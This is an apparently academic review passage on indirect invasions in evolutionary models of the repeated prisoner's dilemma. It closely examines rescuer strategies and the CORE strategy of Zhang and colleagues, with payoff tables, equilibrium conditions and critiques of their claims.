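TFT was best at rescuing ALLC from ALLD. ALLD earns nothing against it in the long run, and errors then help ALLC replace TFT, because TFT earns only 2 against itself while ALLC and TFT earn 4 against each other. Firm-but-fair, which plays like TFT but also cooperates after mutual defection, came second. It earns 3 against itself, so it is harder for ALLC to replace. WSLS and three others suppressed ALLD but tended to remain dominant instead of giving way to ALLC. WSLS, for example, earns 4.5 against ALLC.

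Four rescuers made a takeover by ALLD more likely than it was with no rescuer. One was ALLD itself. The other three cooperate with ALLD in almost every round, and they earn more against ALLC than ALLC players earn against one another.

Intermediate values of μ worked best, because ALLD wins if there are too few rescuers and the rescuers may take over if there are too many. When the signal came only after ALLD had reached 25 players, TFT was the only one of the 16 strategies that could still bring the chance of restoring ALLC close to 1. A wider search that included strategies that randomise, in populations of 50, again favoured rescuers that fully cooperate with ALLC and fully defect against ALLD.

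In the infinite-population version, ALLC turns into TFT at a constant rate, whether or not defectors are present. With b = 5 and c = 1, ALLD dies out from any mixed population if this rate is at least about 0.096. At this minimum rate, the population settles at 78% ALLC and 22% TFT, the highest share of ALLC in any stable mixture. With b = 3, the highest share is 62%.

The rescue depends heavily on when TFT appears. In ordinary models, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, so ALLD may appear in an ALLC population long before TFT does. The rescue also depends on errors to remove TFT afterwards. Without them, whether TFT or ALLC remained would be a matter of chance.

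### What the simulations count

None of this shows which strategies displace reciprocators most often. García and van Veelen count indirect invasions separately from other exits, but they do not break them down by which neutral mutant made the invasion possible or which strategy then invaded.

Other studies measure related aspects of how a resident strategy is displaced. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* records how many mutants it takes on average to displace a resident. ALLD is easier to displace, and GTFT harder, when players remember all their payoffs than when their memory is limited. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) starts from six different residents and runs each population until everyone has switched to another strategy. These runs could show whether a third strategy helped displace the resident if they also recorded which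 strategies were present during the switch.

Knight and colleagues test the widest range of strategies, but only in pairs. They found that strong invaders are generally cooperative strategies that retaliate. In pairwise results, a neutral mutant such as ALLC in a TFT population appears only as a strategy with an average chance of taking over, so we can't tell from them which third strategies could invade as it spreads.

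Brembs describes a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which GTFT replaced a strategy close to TFT, more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defecting strategies then invaded. The most common defecting strategy resembled grim trigger, which defects almost permanently when errors are frequent enough.

In another of their simulations, with 16 strategies and errors, firm-but-fair and WSLS displaced TFT whenever it became common. The next invader was a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 1.67 against firm-but-fair, which earns only 1.5 against itself. This strategy, not ALLD, was the first to exploit the forgiving players. ALLD and grim trigger displaced it later in the cycle, and TFT returned.

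ALLC followed by ALLD is the usual example in the literature, partly because its payoffs are easy to calculate, so its popularity is weak evidence of how often it occurs among all possible routes. It may be common in automata simulations because each step takes only a single mutation, while TF2T needs an extra state. A different mutation scheme could reverse that advantage, so a useful count would have to report results for several schemes.

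### Third strategies to try first

For a resident that never defects first, a reasonable order is:

1. **ALLC with ALLD.** Calculate the share of ALLC at which ALLD can enter. If players make errors, check first whether ALLC gains on the resident or loses to it.
2. **TF2T with STFT and the alternator.** These find residents and neutral mutants that punish too late, which ALLD can miss.
3. **A constant 1% of STFT.** Add it to a mixture of the resident and each neutral mutant, and see which of the two it favours.
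4. **GTFT with ALLD.** Try values of q on both sides of 1 − c/(δb).
5. **An extortioner.** Use it mainly as a tie-breaker, since ALLD is the stronger exploiter.

If the resident ever defects against a copy of itself, the first test needs a mutant that makes the same moves but never punishes, in place of ALLC. For a resident that always defects, the first test uses STFT as the neutral mutant and TFT as the strategy that profits. In a reputation game, ALLC is the better strategy to test first, because the contest with ALLD may look the same under every norm.

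## A worked case: CURE, CORE and unconditional cooperators

In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a strategy called CORE and report that it withstands both direct and indirect invasions. One of their examples is a strategy that slightly outperforms CORE in a pairwise contest but loses to it once ALLC is present. The study uses most of the methods described so far, so it is a good one to check from start to finish. It uses an infinitely repeated donation game, usually with slips in 0.1% of moves. The calculations below use c = 1.

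### Two strategies that keep count

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced CURE (cumulative reciprocity) in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*. A CURE player counts how often each side has defected and cooperates unless the partner's defections exceed its own by more than a margin Δ. With Δ = 1, CURE cooperates with an ALLD player for two rounds, then defects from the third round on because ALLD is two defections ahead. CURE keeps cooperating after a single mistaken defection.

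Li and colleagues prove that CURE and its partner earn the same in the long run, whatever the partner does. In their experiment, where 10% of moves went wrong, CURE was the only one of eight strategies that correctly predicted all 20 decisions of a substantial number of participants.

CORE, short for coordinated reciprocity, counts matching moves. Its counter starts at 0, and CORE cooperates only when the counter stands at a threshold θ*. After each round, the counter changes as follows:

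- If both players made the same move, it rises by 1, up to θ*.
- If they made different moves while it was below θ*, it falls by 1, but not below 0.
- If they made different moves while it was at θ*, it returns to 0.

With θ* = 3 and no errors, CORE makes these moves:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against CORE** | D | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |
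| **Against ALLD** | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | C |
| **Against ALLC** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Mutual defection counts as a match, so two CORE players defect for three rounds and then cooperate. ALLD also matches CORE's defection for three rounds, then exploits CORE once, which resets the counter to 0. ALLC cooperates while CORE defects, so without errors the counter stays at 0. An error can produce a match, but a mismatch usually follows and cancels it. At an error rate of 0.1%, CORE's counter is at 3 in only about four of every million rounds against ALLC.

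With θ* = 1, a single match brings the counter to the threshold and a single mismatch resets it. CORE then cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round, which is the rule for WSLS. The only difference is that CORE defects in the first round, which doesn't matter in an endless game with errors.

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) describes the all-or-none strategies. An AONk player cooperates only if the players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. With θ* = 2, CORE is AON2, so it cooperates only after two matching rounds in a row.

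From θ* = 3 upwards, the two families differ. Any mismatch restarts an AON player's count, whereas a CORE player below the threshold loses only one step. The smaller loss helps CORE players when a second slip interrupts the recovery from the first. With 1% errors and a count of 10, CORE players cooperate in 82.3% of their moves with each other and AON10 players in 81.2%. Two members of the CORE team had already studied this weakness of AON in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and Wang, 2024), which found that AON strategies with long memories do poorly because one slip sets off so many rounds of defection.

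### The equilibrium condition

While the counter is below θ*, CORE defects whatever its partner does. A partner who cooperates then pays c, gets nothing back and delays the count, so defecting is the best reply. At the threshold, the partner can cooperate and earn b − c in every round, or defect, earn b once and then earn 0 for θ* rounds. A partner who always takes the second option is playing ALLD and averages b/(θ* + 1). When errors are rare, CORE is therefore an equilibrium if b/(θ* + 1) ≤ b − c, which rearranges to

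θ* ≥ c/(b − c)

Zhang and colleagues give this condition. For θ* = 1 it becomes b ≥ 2c, in line with the earlier result for WSLS. AONk has the same condition with k in place of θ*, because ALLD goes through the same cycle against it.

A CORE population that only just meets the condition has almost no protection against groups of defectors. CORE's basin against ALLD covers a fraction 1 − c/(θ*(b − c)) of the mixtures. This is zero at the equilibrium threshold and reaches one half only when θ* is twice as high:

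| θ* | CORE's basin at b = 1.5 | CORE's basin at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

### Six pairwise contests

Zhang and colleagues ran their pairwise contests at b = 1.5 and judged each by which strategy had the larger basin of attraction. ALLD did better than CORE at θ* = 3 and worse at higher thresholds, as the formula predicts.

CORE had the larger basin of attraction against TFT, WSLS and an extortioner. TFT and CORE earn the same payoff when they play each other, so the outcome depends on what each earns against its own kind, and errors halve TFT's cooperative payoff when it plays itself. Extortioners do badly once they are common.

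WSLS is not an equilibrium at b = 1.5, because it needs b ≥ 2. Against a high-threshold CORE player, WSLS cooperates in about every second round and gets nothing in return. CORE earns about 0.75 from WSLS, more than the 0.5 that WSLS players earn from one another, so CORE can invade WSLS even when rare.

AON5 beats CORE when θ* is below 5, because CORE is the first to cooperate and AON5 exploits it. Zhang and colleagues write that CORE has the advantage above 5. If we trace the two rules in error-free play, the change seems to come later. At θ* = 6, 7 or 8, each player exploits the other once per cycle. At 9 they end up cooperating, and at 10 CORE exploits AON5 twice as often as AON5 exploits CORE.

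CURE was the only one of the six whose basin remained larger than half, and it was only slightly larger. The equal-payoff result explains why. CURE and CORE earn the same from each other, so those payoffs cancel in the basin test and only self-play matters. After an error, two CORE players lose θ* rounds of cooperation, while two CURE players lose very little. With θ* = 10, Δ = 3 and an error rate of 0.1%, CORE players cooperate in 97.9% of their moves with each other and CURE players in 99.9%.

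The two strategies hardly cooperate with each other, however. They settle into a cycle of θ* rounds of mutual defection followed by two rounds in which each exploits the other once.

### What ALLC changes

The three-strategy contests use b = 2. In one of them, ALLC spreads through a population of CURE, CORE gains on ALLC, and the population ends up entirely CORE. The payoffs below show why. They assume θ* = 10 and leave out the small losses that slips cause in self-play:

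| Payoff to row | against CURE | against ALLC | against CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CURE** | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| **ALLC** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **CORE** | 0.08 | 2 | 1 |

CORE earns very little from CURE but earns 2 from ALLC, which it exploits in almost every round. A few CORE players can therefore invade a mixture of CURE and ALLC once ALLC makes up more than 11/23 (about 48%) of the mixture.

As in the triangle with TFT, ALLC and ALLD, entry does not guarantee takeover. CURE earns more than ALLC from CORE partners, so the ratio of CURE to ALLC rises while CORE is present. Let x be the share of CURE and y the share of ALLC. The replicator equation keeps any population on the line

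2x + y(b − c)/b = 1

on that line, so no path can cross it. CORE wins from the side with less CURE. When CORE is rare, this means that ALLC must exceed b/(b + c), or two thirds. Between 48% and 67% ALLC, CORE spreads for a while and then dies out, leaving more CURE than before.

Zhang and colleagues describe ALLC's entry as a neutral invasion, which is nearly right. CURE players sometimes retaliate after slips, so ALLC earns slightly more from a CURE partner than another CURE player does. The formulas of Li and colleagues give a difference of about ε(b − c)/(1 + 2Δ), or 0.00014 with Δ = 3 and 0.1% errors. Strictly speaking, the route from CURE to CORE is therefore two direct invasions, though in a population of a few hundred, ALLC's invasion would look just like drift.

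This small advantage explains how CORE can be globally stable in this triangle, as the study reports. Under the replicator equation, ALLC eventually grows common enough for CORE to win. But CORE's share first falls far below that of a single player in any real population, so in a finite population, new CORE mutants would have to arrive at the right time for CORE to win.

The study estimates CURE's payoffs by simulation, which makes such a small difference hard to detect. After a million rounds, the average payoff still has a random error of roughly 0.00007, about half the difference. Here the exact formulas confirm that ALLC has the advantage, but with more complicated rivals a simulation could easily give the wrong sign.

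Changing b from 1.5 to 2 between the pairwise and three-way contests also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the third strategy. The change matters little for CURE, which leads CORE in self-play at both values. CORE takes over above 60% ALLC at b = 1.5 and above 67% at b = 2. The change matters more for ALLD because, at θ* = 3, ALLD has the larger basin when b = 1.5 but CORE has the larger basin when b = 2.

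The other two triangles involve ALLD and a generous zero-determinant strategy. In one, the ALLD and CORE corners are stable, and in the other, all three corners are. The panel letters differ between the text and the caption, so it is unclear which outcome belongs to which set of strategies.

Li and colleagues found that ALLC, ALLD and CURE can coexist stably, so ALLC does not always lead to the loss of CURE. CORE is more dangerous to CURE than ALLD is, because CORE players cooperate with each other once they are common.

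### From 16 rivals to 65,536

For larger sets of strategies, Zhang and colleagues simulate a finite population with very rare mutations. They add CORE to the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, and then to the 65,536 that remember two. Adding CORE with θ* of at least 8 sharply increases cooperation, even when it is only one of 65,537 strategies. When they also include CURE, CORE is more common than CURE.

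The text gives b = 1.2 for the main result, but the caption gives b = 2, which would make it a very different test. Hilbe and colleagues searched all 65,536 strategies for fully cooperative equilibria and found eleven, all of which behave like AON1, AON2 or a delayed version of AON1. AON2 is the least demanding and needs b ≥ 1.5. CORE therefore has no rival in the set that can sustain cooperation at b = 1.2, but it would have to compete with AON2 at b = 2. The text's explanation, which refers to an equilibrium threshold of θ* = 5, fits only b = 1.2.

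Rare mutation also contributes to the low cooperation without CORE. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, populations of 1,000 players with the same 65,536 strategies and a mutation rate of 1% reached the maximum payoff in every game tested. Populations usually lost cooperation when reciprocators drifted towards leniency, and a diverse mix of strategies slowed that drift. CORE's contribution may therefore be much smaller in large populations with frequent mutation.

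The last test sets CORE against 241 strategies from the Axelrod Python library, including classic strategies, finite-state machines and strategies that look for patterns in their partners' moves. Zhang and colleagues used thresholds of 5 and 10, an error rate of 1% and ten runs for each setting. They report that CORE consistently did better than the library's strategies when b was at least 1.4.

This range of rivals is much wider, but the error rate puts some of them at a disadvantage. Grim trigger, which came second in one of Knight and colleagues' rankings of invaders, does badly when there are errors, whereas CORE is designed to recover from them.

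### Does CORE avoid indirect invasion?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the triangles that CORE resists simple strategies and "thus avoids indirect invasions by others". But the triangles cover very few third strategies, and ALLC cannot begin an indirect invasion of CORE when θ* is 2 or more, because CORE exploits it. The contest with CURE and ALLC shows how CORE can displace another strategy, but it does not test how secure CORE is as a resident. That test requires a mutant that cooperates with CORE but is easier to exploit.

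When players make no errors, the theorem that no strategy is RAII guarantees that such a mutant exists, since CORE is a finite automaton with θ* + 1 states. Changing one transition, so that a partner's defection at the threshold no longer resets the counter, produces a neutral mutant that defects for θ* rounds and then cooperates unconditionally. In the simulations of *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a single mutation could make this change. At b = 2 and θ* = 10, ALLD can invade in a very long game once this mutant exceeds 45% of the population.

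Errors expose this particular mutant. After the first slip, it keeps cooperating while CORE defects, and in an endless game it loses heavily. Errors do much less to remove another mutant, which is CORE itself with a lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength that CORE players with different thresholds usually manage to cooperate. For θ* = 2 and θ* = 5, it happens like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
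|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **θ* = 2** | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| **θ* = 5** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | C |

After two matches, the first player cooperates too early, loses c and gets nothing in return. The mismatch sets the second player's counter back only one step, so each three-round cycle moves it one step closer to 5. Both players reach their thresholds after round 11 and cooperate until the next error. As errors become rarer, these delays matter less, and the low-threshold mutant approaches neutrality.

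ALLD can then exploit the mutant. At b = 1.2, ALLD earns 0.4 from a CORE mutant with θ* = 2, twice what cooperators earn from each other. If the residents have θ* = 10, ALLD can enter once the mutant exceeds 31% of the population and takes over if the mutant exceeds 62.5%.

CORE with θ* = 2 is the same strategy as AON2, so this mutant was already among the 65,536 rivals. Errors probably kept it rare. After a slip, the mutant and a θ* = 10 player take 26 rounds to restore cooperation, and the θ* = 10 player exploits the mutant in eight of them. Two θ* = 10 players need only ten rounds. At b = 1.2, the mutant therefore earns about 22ε less than the residents. At the study's error rate of 0.1%, the difference is 0.022, and the strong selection in these simulations would select against the mutant. At an error rate of 0.001%, the difference would be 0.0002, small enough for the mutant to drift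 in a population of 100.

More elaborate mutants can be almost neutral even at 0.1% errors. Suppose a mutant plays like CORE with θ* = 10 until its partner defects in the first round of renewed cooperation twice in a row, then cooperates for 100 rounds before starting again. CORE partners trigger this by accident about twice in a billion rounds, so the mutant loses less than a millionth of a unit of payoff per round. ALLD triggers it every time, earns about 1 per round from the mutant at b = 1.2, and can invade once the mutant makes up about a tenth of the population.

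No strategy that remembers only two rounds can follow such a rule, and there is little reason to include a strategy that can in a general library. The large tests are therefore evidence that CORE resists the strategies they include, but they do not justify a general claim that CORE avoids indirect invasion.

Zhang and colleagues also let 50 versions of CORE compete, with thresholds from 1 to 50. A moderate threshold was the most common at every value of b they tried. They explain that low thresholds fail to keep out other strategies and high ones reduce payoffs in self-play. Adding ALLD to that population and repeating the runs at lower error rates would directly test the route through low thresholds. The test would be stronger if the simulation also recorded which strategy replaced CORE each time.
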